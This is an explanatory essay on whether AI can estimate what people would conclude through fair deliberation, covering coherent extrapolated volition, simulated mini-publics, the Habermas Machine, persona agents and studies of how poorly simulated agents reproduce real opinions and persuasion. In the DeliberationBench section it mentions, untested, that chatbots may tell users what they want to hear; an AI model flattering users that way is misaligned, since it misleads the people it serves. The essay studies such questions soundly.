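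The example counts against judging a reform by how closely it resembles the ideal, but it also shows the risk of comparing only the available options. A reformer who saw the number fall from 30 to 18 might reject anonymity for good, although it is part of the best of the four arrangements. To avoid this mistake, she needs some idea of the conditions under which anonymity would work. She can't get that just by comparing two existing practices, but she needs much less than a complete picture of ideal deliberation, which wouldn't tell her which change to make first.

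Estlund would use the ideal to find breakdowns in real discussion rather than as a plan to copy. He compares the rules of good discussion to the duty not to interrupt, which holds while most people observe it and may lapse when everybody is interrupting. If power already favours one side, the other may sometimes push back with methods an ideal discussion would exclude, such as heckling or picketing. The aim is a result closer to the one an ideal discussion would have produced. He accepts that this doesn't restore the ideal. When two people hold guns to each other's heads, neither can dictate terms as easily as if only one were armed, but they are not having a free discussion. The Ithaca speak-out, which banned journalists, fits this pattern of pushing back.

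He would keep stricter rules for courts and legislatures, partly because they can come closer to the ideal and partly because people can protest elsewhere. In ordinary politics he allows the extra pressure only to people whose views are not getting a due hearing, so someone has to judge who those people are. That judgment is difficult precisely when the shared concepts are at fault. An official who sincerely considered Wood's reasons personal would have seen no imbalance for her to correct and would have thought she was making a scene.

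The theory of second best also affects the two parts of Dieleman's proposal differently. Fricker's account can still help people detect an injustice, whatever else is wrong with a discussion. It is a less reliable model for designing a discussion, because removing one injustice may aggravate another.

### When real people object

Suppose the mayor announces that everyone in town would agree to scrap the night bus if they had a fair and informed discussion. The cleaners who ride it object. Someone persuaded by Mills would tell the mayor that this imaginary agreement has no authority, because he has imagined a town in which nobody ever looked down on cleaners. They would say he should defend his decision with reasons that apply to the town he governs.

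However, refusing every appeal to an imagined fair discussion may rule out some useful arguments. When a shop assistant turned Patricia Williams away, some white customers might have approved and objected to any rule that made the shop let her in. A good answer to them seems to be that their objection would not survive a fair discussion. Mills could say more directly that the objection is racist, and nobody needs to imagine a discussion to see that in such a clear case. Imagining one is more useful where people disagree about whether an objection rests on prejudice.

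Under Dieleman's repair, the mayor would treat the objection as possible evidence that something has gone wrong. He should find out whether the council believed the cleaners' reports and understood why the bus matters to them. If the council didn't, he has poor grounds for saying what the cleaners would agree to. Even if it did, he can't infer that they would agree, because people can get a fair hearing and still disagree with the result.

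A defender of the ideal can let both sides appeal to it, but the mayor has the harder case to make. Habermas's principle requires agreement from everyone affected, so the cleaners need only show that one person would still have good reason to refuse under ideal conditions, while the mayor has to show that nobody would. He may reply that their objection rests on an error or a prejudice that a fair discussion would remove. Sometimes that will be true, but he is then judging which objections count, and his own judgement may be prejudiced.

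Habermas insists on an actual discussion, but real discussions always fall short of the ideal, so someone still has to work out what difference the shortfall made. Estlund warns that the greater the shortfall, the more a philosopher's own point of view will affect the answer. A mayor is no better placed to judge, but if he thinks the cleaners object only because they don't know how few people ride the bus, he can show them the figures and ask again.

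## How could a machine estimate what people would conclude together?

The mayor can show the cleaners his figures and ask again, because they live in the same town and the question concerns one bus. Nobody could consult people this way about every delicate question put to a chatbot, or find out by asking them what humanity would want if it knew far more than it does. Some AI researchers therefore propose having a machine estimate the answer. In the most ambitious proposal, the machine works out everyone's considered wishes by itself, while in a more modest one it helps a few people write a paragraph.

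### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, asked what a machine far more intelligent than people should do if its designers could give it any goal. He called his answer coherent extrapolated volition. According to the Arbital web page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine should do roughly what people alive today would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control.

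Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would want if she understood more. In Arbital's example, someone asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. Her friend finds only lemonade and brings that, guessing she would have asked for it if she had looked inside. Yudkowsky's machine would do this for everyone, using a model of each person's mind, and then look for wishes that most of these extrapolated people share. Nearly all of them would presumably object to being turned into paperclips, so the machine should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because they would probably still disagree about those.

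The result need not follow the majority. A few people with a strong preference could outweigh many with a weak one, and according to Arbital, a minority who care about animals should be able to protect them this way. But minority influence can also go badly wrong. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. One person in a hundred would like to create a hell for everyone else. The others value heaven at 1 and hell at −100. If the talks fail, they face a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, which averages −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so the people who want hell can demand almost everything in return for sparing the rest. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection, and in 2023 Yudkowsky accepted it as a sufficient reason not to start from such a lottery.

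Coherent extrapolated volition goes beyond full information as a standard. People who had considered every argument would presumably have come across some that use concepts nobody has invented yet, so they would have the concept that Carmita Wood lacked. But they wouldn't need to learn it from Wood, because on Arbital's description the machine supplies the knowledge and the arguments. Nobody would have to listen to anybody else, just as a council with a perfect record of bus departures wouldn't have to listen to its cleaners.

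Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation. Arbital concedes that even the phrase "know more" is complicated and depends on values, and it advises against making the extrapolation the goal of the first very advanced AI.

### Recording some deliberations and simulating the rest

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described a system for deciding questions such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke, or what it should say to someone who asks about abortion. He thought a small team could build it with the language models of the time. Technology companies mostly decide such questions themselves. A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss an issue. It would have a better claim to speak for society, but Leike put the cost of a reasonably representative one at hundreds of thousands of dollars,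 and there are millions of questions to decide.

He would therefore record some real deliberations and train a model to extend them to new questions:

1. Staff pick out chatbot conversations that raise contested questions of value.
2. People from varied backgrounds discuss these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts. The organizers record the discussions, and each participant writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind her views.
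3. Engineers train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's description.
4. When a new question arises, copies of the model with different descriptions discuss it, and a rule such as a vote turns the discussion into an answer.

Leike prefers these personal histories to demographic labels because people of the same age, sex or race often disagree. He imagines a button beside each chatbot answer that lets the user contest it by starting a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the debate or join in. He estimates that one dollar would buy a deliberation that would take people dozens of hours. He does not want this to replace human decisions on important matters.

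Leike presents the system as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it idealizes participants much less. The simulated participants are meant to think as people do now, so somebody has to record new deliberations when moral views change. If organizers had recorded deliberations among the residents of Ithaca in 1974, the model would have learned to call a secretary's reasons for quitting "personal", and would have applied that label to thousands of new cases until somebody made new recordings.

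### The Habermas Machine

A team largely from Google DeepMind built a system that leaves much more to people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine. It helps a small group, usually of five, to write a joint statement on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
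2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects statements to show the group. The rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting their supporters' votes.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves and write private critiques of the winner.
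6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the participants rank those too.

The machine mediates between real people and doesn't replace them. It estimates their preferences in the third step, but they can then vote and object. This protection is incomplete because they can rank only the statements they are shown. If the second model estimates a participant's preferences wrongly, perhaps because she writes in a dialect it handles badly, she may never see the statement she would have liked best.

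To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and asked one member of each to write a rival statement. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had instructions and the promise of a bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so professionals might do better. Outside readers judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, the two qualities that matter most to someone who expects to be ignored.

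The critiques made a difference. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques above those that didn't.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another, and that Habermas did not want deliberation organized around reaching consensus. Habermas also thought that people must actually argue with one another, but these participants write only to the machine.

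*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by members of the machine's team, describes a less demanding goal, common ground. In linguistics, this term means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A statement could set out where a group disagrees and so prepare the group for a vote or a negotiation. This partly answers Volpe, because participants don't have to reach the same view.

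But what people accept for the sake of a conversation may include assumptions that put one of them at a disadvantage. At the Ithaca meeting, a system that picks the statement most likely to be endorsed would probably choose the more familiar appeal for courtesy over a statement that a boss's advances were a form of discrimination. Wood could criticize that appeal, but the system would then have to turn her critique into a statement that four other people would also endorse.

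### Simulated participants

Participants in the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and return. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to spare people this work by delegating deliberation to AI representatives. The simplest simulation needs only a chatbot. A council officer could ask it to write a conversation between imaginary residents with different views of the night bus. A more careful officer would copy the procedure of a good mini-public by having the chatbot describe a varied set of residents, divide them into small groups and give them balanced information. She would then ask it to generate their discussion of the values at stake, the town's options and the cost of each, followed by a report.

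Each simulated resident is a persona agent, a language model instructed to speak as a person with a given description. The conversation might give a new facilitator useful practice or suggest an argument that the council had missed. But no cleaner has contributed to it, and the "cleaner" agent can draw only on its description and what the model has learned about cleaners. The conversation also tends to be more orderly than a real one. If everyone takes turns and politely acknowledges the last speaker, the transcript may look fairer than any meeting the town has held.

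Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to define when an artificial participant faithfully represents a particular person. One could require it to make every remark with the same probability as she would. They find this too strict, because differences in wording may not matter, and also too lax, because small errors can build up as a discussion goes on. They prefer to compare outcomes. Let *g*ᵢ(ω) be how much participant *i* benefits from outcome ω, for instance how strongly she agrees with the final statement. The representatives are faithful if, for every participant,

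E[*g*ᵢ(ω) when the representatives take part] = E[*g*ᵢ(ω) when the people take part],

where E is the average over the ways the discussion might go. Jarrett and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by the largest gap between the two sides across a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes.

They tested the idea on 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine research, and the test covered people and questions absent from the training data. The models wrote only the critiques, based on opinions that real people had written. When models trained on such critiques replaced everyone in a group, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, while untrained models lowered it significantly. Another model predicted this agreement, and nobody asked the participants whether they agreed.

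A model representing a participant can lose that person's concerns. In one example, a participant had warned that if a wealth tax was too severe, rich people would leave and take their money with them. The larger trained model's response kept this worry. The smaller model's response left it out and endorsed the draft as capturing "the nuances of the issue well".

Replacing one person's critique made less difference than replacing everyone's, even when the replacement was poor. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques, but Tessler and colleagues report that it gave dissenting views a prominent place. Both could be true if the mediator responds to two dissenters out of five but overlooks an unexpected point raised by only one participant.

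If a procedure ignores everything a cleaner says, the definition counts a representative who repeats her complaint, one who praises the bus company and one who says nothing as equally faithful, because the outcome is the same. The definition allows for a wider set of procedures, and one that gave weight to her complaint would expose the bad representatives, but the experiment used only one mediator. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for trying out procedures. They warn against using these representatives in place of accountable people, and note that the models copy the biases of those they imitate.

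### Judging AI by past Deliberative Polls

Real deliberations can also be used to evaluate AI systems that talk to people one at a time. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of citizens answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the questionnaire again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose that an AI's influence on opinion is more likely to be legitimate if it moves people in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll does. They hope that people who disagree about tax or climate policy can still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change someone's mind.

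They took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including climate policy, voting, taxes and chatbot behaviour. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six leading models of 2025. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the polls. This association was statistically significant and did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell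 users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

They also acknowledge that no process is free of bias, since experts still choose what goes into the briefing materials. The discussions could be biased too. Suppose that a fair hearing would raise support for two proposals by one point each and lower support for two others by one point each. The case for the second proposal rests on cleaners' testimony, which participants in the poll unfairly disbelieve, so support for it falls by one point in the poll instead of rising. If a chatbot changed its users' support exactly as a fair hearing would, the correlation between its results and the poll's would be only about 0.58, whereas a chatbot that reproduced the participants' disbelief would have a correlation of 1.

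If prejudice had instead halved every shift, the correlation wouldn't change. Credibility deficits therefore distort the comparison mainly when some proposals depend more than others on speakers whom people distrust. Hewitt and colleagues did not measure who believed whom in the four polls, so nobody can tell from their data whether this happened. They recommend investigating large disagreements between a chatbot and a poll one by one, and advise against training models to match the polls. Such an investigation might reveal why the second proposal lost support, but it would be less likely to reveal a missing concept, because the organizers wrote the proposals in advance and participants could only rate them.

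### Where injustice can enter an estimate

Suppose the town council builds Leike's system to decide about its buses. The council could wrong the cleaners in choosing whom to record, how to describe people, how to weigh their contributions, how to summarize the results and what to count as success.

Leike acknowledges that the people the organizers record have much more influence than everyone else. Cleaners who work at night, for example, may be asleep during the sessions and go unrecorded. He sees an advantage in the model's ability to simulate people nobody recorded, such as an Asian transgender man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes Greg Egan's novels. But the model would have to fill in the details of such a person from its other training data, and Leike lists harmful stereotypes in that data among the drawbacks of his plan. He recommends continually checking some results against real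 people, which works only if the people described exist.

Descriptions that people write themselves can still leave out what matters. Before the speak-out, Kate Harps might have written that she was bad at coping with her job. A woman who fears that readers will take her husband's violence as evidence about Black men has reason not to mention it. A model that used these descriptions to imitate both women perfectly would reproduce Harps's misunderstanding and the other woman's silence.

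The council then has to decide how much each contribution counts. Leike notes that ordinary voting tends to neglect a minority's strongly held views, and considers quadratic voting as an alternative, in which each voter gets a budget of credits and casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n*² credits. With 100 credits, a cleaner who cares only about the night bus can cast ten votes on it, while a resident who spreads her credits evenly over 25 issues casts two on each. Three such cleaners would outvote twelve such residents, by 30 to 24. Quadratic voting helps only if the simulated cleaners care as much as the real ones do. The vote also comes after the discussion. If the recorded residents talked over the cleaners, a faithful model will make the simulated residents do the same, which may change the simulated cleaners' minds before they vote.

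A summary can lose a complaint that everybody heard. In the Habermas Machine experiment, five opinions of average length would total about 325 words, while the machine's statements averaged 126. "The last bus leaves early and strands us" could become "some residents have concerns about reliability". The depot manager might endorse that wording, but the council could no longer tell from it what to fix.

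Finally, the council needs some way to tell whether the system works. Leike thinks the closest measure of what he wants is whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones. By that measure, a simulation that dismissed the cleaners exactly as a real mini-public had would be a complete success. He also suggests asking the recorded participants how well the model represents them. The cleaners could then object, but only if the organizers had recorded some of them. The council might keep adjusting the system until nobody complained, but the result could still be flawed. Arbital warns that a project that went through a dozen definitions of extrapolated volition would probably settle on the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

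## Do simulated people think and change like those they represent?

A simulated town meeting could estimate what residents would conclude only if the simulated cleaners started with roughly the same opinions as real cleaners and changed their minds because of what the others said. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language models met both conditions, using Korean surveys and a real Deliberative Poll.

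### Starting opinions

Jang and colleagues took 640 fictional Koreans from a public collection, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each came with a short life story. The persona agents chose between two positions on each of eight questions from two national surveys, on the environment and the low birth rate.

The share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of survey respondents choosing it by an average of 31 percentage points with the main model, GPT-6-sol, and by 23 to 31 points with the other models. For example, nearly every GPT-6-sol persona preferred flexible work for parents to a higher cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents.

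A council also couldn't rely on the agents to show which groups favour what. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the GPT-6-sol personas matched the direction of the survey's difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times, which is about what chance would produce. Even where the real groups differed by more than five points, the personas reversed the difference more often than they matched it.

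The personas also differed less within groups than real people did. Jang and colleagues asked for a first and second choice on three environmental questions, each with eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, while two personas matched on those traits did so 46% to 47% of the time. Fifty agents simulating cleaners might therefore give the council far fewer than fifty different opinions.

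The average gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 when the persona included sex, age, education and region. Adding the life story didn't reduce it further, leaving it at 31. But those stories were invented, so this doesn't refute Leike's plan to have real participants write their own. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the results might be better with it on.

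Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, offer an explanation for some of these failures. Online text rarely reveals its author's identity, and when a text mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore produce what sighted people imagine blind people would say.

To test this, they recruited 3,200 participants covering 16 American identities. Some answered questions as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. They compared four models' answers with both sets of human answers on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons for each question. Asked what life is like in America for a person with a given identity, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16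 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the same was true for women in 26 of 48 comparisons. One model, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, wrote that it might not be able to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

The most lopsided result, 23 of 24, was for White people, so marginalized groups aren't the only ones the models misportray. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention being White, whereas others do. They think the harm is greater for groups that others have long spoken for. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for instance, have campaigned for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Wang and colleagues connect this with epistemic injustice. It doesn't quite fit the idea of a credibility deficit, because a council that completely trusted the "cleaner" agent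 would still hear someone else's idea of a cleaner.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Non-binary personas kept complaining that others ignored their pronouns, while one real respondent explained that he used both "he" and "they". Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black respondents. Raising the setting that controls randomness made the text incoherent before it became as varied as people's. These models dated from 2023, but the Korean personas show that models from 2026 still give less varied answers than people do.

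### Agents that know their user

An agent that has interviewed the person it represents has more information about her than a demographic label provides. On the *Habermolt* platform, a user's agent interviews her and keeps a written memory of her views. It checks the open deliberations at intervals she sets and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion on her behalf and ranks the proposed group statements, adding one of its own if it judges that an important position is missing. A voting rule picks the winning statement. The user can also send her agent to a particular deliberation, but it first interviews her on that topic.

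Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those that followed a topic interview. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745 when written from memory and 0.649 after interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the problem probably isn't limited to one model. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

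This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from agents acting alone. People who sit through an interview may also have more unusual views. Similar opinions can both be accurate if the users agree. Still, the repeated opening suggests that the agents were often reproducing the model's usual output on a topic rather than their users' views.

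Users could have corrected this. They can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email invites them to check something the agent did. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the platform, only 8 revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may never have checked them. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future contributions, so the user would have to find and fix the old ones herself.

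### When models predict people well

Other researchers have had much better results. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on published survey results from about 40 European countries. The model takes a question and the national result, and predicts how a group's answers differ from that result. It got the direction right for 84% of 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise. Two Claude models without this training scored between 79% and 83%, with half credit when they predicted no difference. Jang and colleagues' main set of personas would get 49% under the same scoring. Imam founded the company that develops the trained model, but that gives no reason to doubt the Claude models' high scores.

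The tasks differed in ways that probably explain much of the gap. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes between having a model answer as each of many individual respondents, then adding up the answers, and asking it for a group's distribution of answers. Jang and colleagues used the first method and Imam the second. A model may correctly predict that older people tend to worry more about crime and still simulate every older person the same way. Imam's models also started from the correct national figure and dealt mostly with familiar kinds of survey question. A simple statistical rule that assumed each group departs from the national result in its usual way already got 77% of the directions right.

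The town council would have trouble using this method. Statistical agencies publish results by age, sex and education, but probably not for cleaners who take the night bus. On a transit operator's survey, an earlier version of Imam's model did worse than assuming that every group answered like the whole sample.

Simulations are much more accurate when they use data about the people being simulated. Imam cites research in which agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as their own earlier answers did. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes. Models trained on some of the choices predicted the rest better than assuming that everyone always sides with the candidate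 closest to their own politics. According to *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), personas drawn from unrelated data rarely did better than basic demographic labels, but matching personas accurately to groups improved the results substantially. Simulation therefore works best for people whose views someone has already recorded, which is less likely for people who are ignored.

Models can also predict how people react to a change even when they get the starting point wrong. If a new argument raises support from 40% to 50% among people and from 80% to 95% among personas, the simulation gets the direction right but puts support far too high both times. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described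 in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. Simulated individuals reproduced the direction of the human results in all three experiments, and simulated groups did so in five of six comparisons. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) mentions similar success with economic field experiments, but also blind spots on sensitive subjects such as gender and ethnicity.

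These results are limited evidence about deliberation, because discussion hardly changed how people reacted to the wording in the original foreign-policy experiments. A simulation could therefore predict the groups' reactions even if its agents had no influence on one another.

### Do the agents persuade one another?

Jang and colleagues tested that influence directly. Each discussion had six agents, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent spoke once after reading everything said so far, then privately reported its position at the end of the round. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides. The agents gave reasons, stayed polite and responded to one another more as the rounds went on, so they appeared to be persuading each other.

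In a control called the sealed monologue, the same agents spoke three times but saw only their own earlier remarks. Their final positions were nearly the same as after a debate. On housing, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured one position after a debate and 5.55 after monologues. The average difference was similarly small in five of the six models.

If agents change their minds just as much when no other agent can reach them, their changes of mind in a debate aren't evidence of persuasion, just as recovery isn't evidence that a drug works if patients recover as often without it. The other agents may still have had some effect, since individual rooms differed slightly more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the monologue, especially on the one question that divided the personas. Perhaps hearing the others' arguments made little difference because each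 agent would have thought of them anyway. People also change their minds by thinking alone, and this study had no human monologues for comparison. But the council wants to know how the cleaners' contribution would affect the outcome, and it can't learn that from a debate that ends the same way without it.

Two further results suggest that the model and the instructions largely determined the outcome. On six of the seven questions tested, GPT-6-sol rooms ended in similar positions whether the agents had all started on one side, all on the other, or evenly split. When a single line in the first round reminded each agent of its chosen position, the share of GPT-6-sol agents changing sides fell from 48% to zero. This difference was barely visible in the transcripts, as rooms where no agent changed sides scored at least as well as the others for justification, respect and responsiveness.

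Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found a similar contrast between good manners and substance in 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents scored 2.94 on a four-point scale of discourse quality, and people scored 2.98. But the agents' views started only about a third as far apart as people's, and discussion moved them slightly further apart, whereas it brought people's views closer together.

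Flechtner also measured whether participants who agree about the reasons agree to the same extent about the policies. The measure compares two correlations for each pair of participants, one between their ratings of the reasons and one between their rankings of the policies. The group's score is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. For example, if a pair's correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the pair's score is 0.6. Two people who disagree about everything can still score well if they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the reasons. Deliberation raised the score by about 0.10 among people and at most about 0.03 among agents. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. This made the agents more varied than people, but discussion still didn't raise their score.

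### Two real polls

The Korean team's hardest test used a 2017 Deliberative Poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The team built 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party, gave the agents short summaries of both sides' arguments and put them in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

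| | Before information | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

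The real panel recommended resuming construction. In all six simulations, most agents ended up in favor of halting it, although every model identified the real outcome when prompted directly. In four of the six models, the monologues ended closer to the real result than the debates did.

Where real groups differed by more than five points before the information stage, the models did put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, far better than on the eight survey questions. The agents' profiles included a political party this time, and nuclear power may divide Korean parties more predictably than parental leave does.

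The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the real participants spent three days together, heard experts and asked them questions. The panel members' views also changed a good deal, despite the steady 59%. More than a third of them were undecided at the start and only 3% at the end. Jang and colleagues couldn't follow individuals from one survey to the next, so they don't know how many people switched sides.

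*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) also found that simulated people changed differently from those they represented. It used models from 2025 or earlier to simulate the 526 participants in America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in 2019. After the event, the real participants were 0.21 points less hostile towards the opposing party on an eleven-point scale. After reading balanced information, GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models' personas became less hostile, by five to seven times as much as the real participants had, and a fifth model's personas hardly changed.

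Wali and Tayyab then replaced the political briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. In both models they tried, the personas' hostility fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the real event's effect. The agents only read, while the people also talked, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. But because unrelated articles also made the simulated partisans less hostile, a drop in hostility after a balanced briefing is poor evidence that its arguments caused the change.

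### The same argument from different sources

Jang and colleagues also gave each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source. When no source was given, 74.5% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. When the argument was attributed to "an expert who has studied this issue", 33.5% switched, and when it was attributed to "another participant in your group", 18.1% did. When it was presented as the agent's own argument from its last turn, 92.6% switched.

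The other models varied widely, but in all six an argument persuaded fewer agents when it came from another participant than when it had no source. In five of them, it also persuaded fewer agents than when it came from an expert. The exception was Claude-Haiku-5.5, where arguments from participants persuaded 18.7% of agents and those from experts persuaded 14.7%.

This is not enough to show testimonial injustice. "Another participant" isn't a marginalized identity and doesn't indicate the speaker's race, sex or class. Everyone is a participant, so the discount applies to all equally. A test for testimonial injustice would have to vary the speaker's social identity.

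It is also unclear how much of the discount is a mistake. A statement without a source may look like an established fact or an instruction, so the agents may have trusted it too much rather than trusting participants too little. People also respond to sources. In one of the experiments that Zhu and colleagues repeated, both the people and the simulated participants thought less of a proposal when it came from an adversary.

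The result does conflict with Cohen's requirement that only the better argument should persuade anyone, because the argument was the same each time. The discount applies to every speaker, but it might affect some more than others. If a council member's agent makes a familiar point, the others may well think of it themselves, but if only the cleaner's agent knows that the last bus leaves early, the others can learn it only from a fellow participant, and they discount what fellow participants say.

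### Surfacing arguments and simulating a population

All this counts against using the agents to predict what a town would decide. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using them to raise arguments that people can then examine for themselves. Over three rounds, the average GPT-6-sol agent went from giving 2.3 distinct reasons to giving 4.1, and about three quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides.

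A simulation that stands in for a population must match how many people hold each opinion and why they change their minds. A simulation used only to list arguments doesn't have to, because the arguments can be checked directly. If an agent suggests that cancelling the night bus would force the hospital to pay for taxis, the council can ask the hospital whether that is true, however many agents agreed and whether or not a real cleaner would have put it that way.

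The agents may not need to play members of social groups to surface arguments. When Wang and colleagues wanted as many different answers as possible, random details such as owning a cat called George generally produced at least as much variety as race, sex or age. Using such details also avoids presenting anyone's view as that of a group.

But a list can still be incomplete, and Jang and colleagues couldn't test for this because the surveys recorded opinions rather than arguments. Repeated runs don't show whether a list is complete either. If the models' training data contain nothing about a bus that leaves early, it may never come up in a thousand simulated meetings, and the council will see a long, balanced list with no obvious gap. The list would be more useful if the council showed it to the cleaners and asked what was missing.

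## Do language models give some speakers less credence?

Suppose the cleaners do tell the council what is missing, and the council passes their comments to a language model. Their comments could get too little weight at three points. Agents in a simulated meeting may discount what the cleaner's agent says, a model that summarizes the comments may leave theirs out, and a model that ranks the comments may place theirs lower because of how they write. Researchers have tested for these problems separately, and a system could pass one test and fail another.

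### When agents answer one another

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how much an agent's second answer depends on which first answer was its own and which was its peer's. They looked at cases where an agent saw only one peer's answer and that answer differed from its own. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 100% because the agent can also give a third answer.

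A gap between them doesn't prove bias, because the agent may have started out more confident in one answer. To separate the two causes, Choi and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs as points spread over the possible answers, where the chance of giving an answer equals its share of the points. After reading both answers, the agent adds *w*(self) points to its own and *w*(peer) points to its peer's. It follows that

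conformity − obstinacy = [(earlier points on peer's answer − earlier points on own answer) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(self))] / total points after the update.

The first difference reflects belief and the second reflects identity. Suppose an agent has 3 points on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it then adds 1 point for itself and 4 for its peer, the peer's answer has 6 of the 10 points, so the agent will switch 60% of the time even though it had preferred its own answer. If it instead adds 2.5 points for each, it will switch 45% of the time.

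Their remedy is to delete the labels that tell the agent which answer is its own, so that it can't favor either answer because of who gave it. The resulting change in the gap between conformity and obstinacy shows how much the labels mattered. They tried this with five fairly small models on four sets of questions, including science, medicine and arithmetic. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels pushed agents towards their peers' answers. The largest effect was for a Qwen model on medical questions, where conformity was 80% and obstinacy 19% with labels, against 51% and 49% without.

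On those questions, removing the labels made agents 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but also 15% less likely to correct a mistake when the peer was right. The method did not always produce balance. A Llama model that had favoured its peer by 15 percentage points on the medical questions favoured itself by 16 without the labels.

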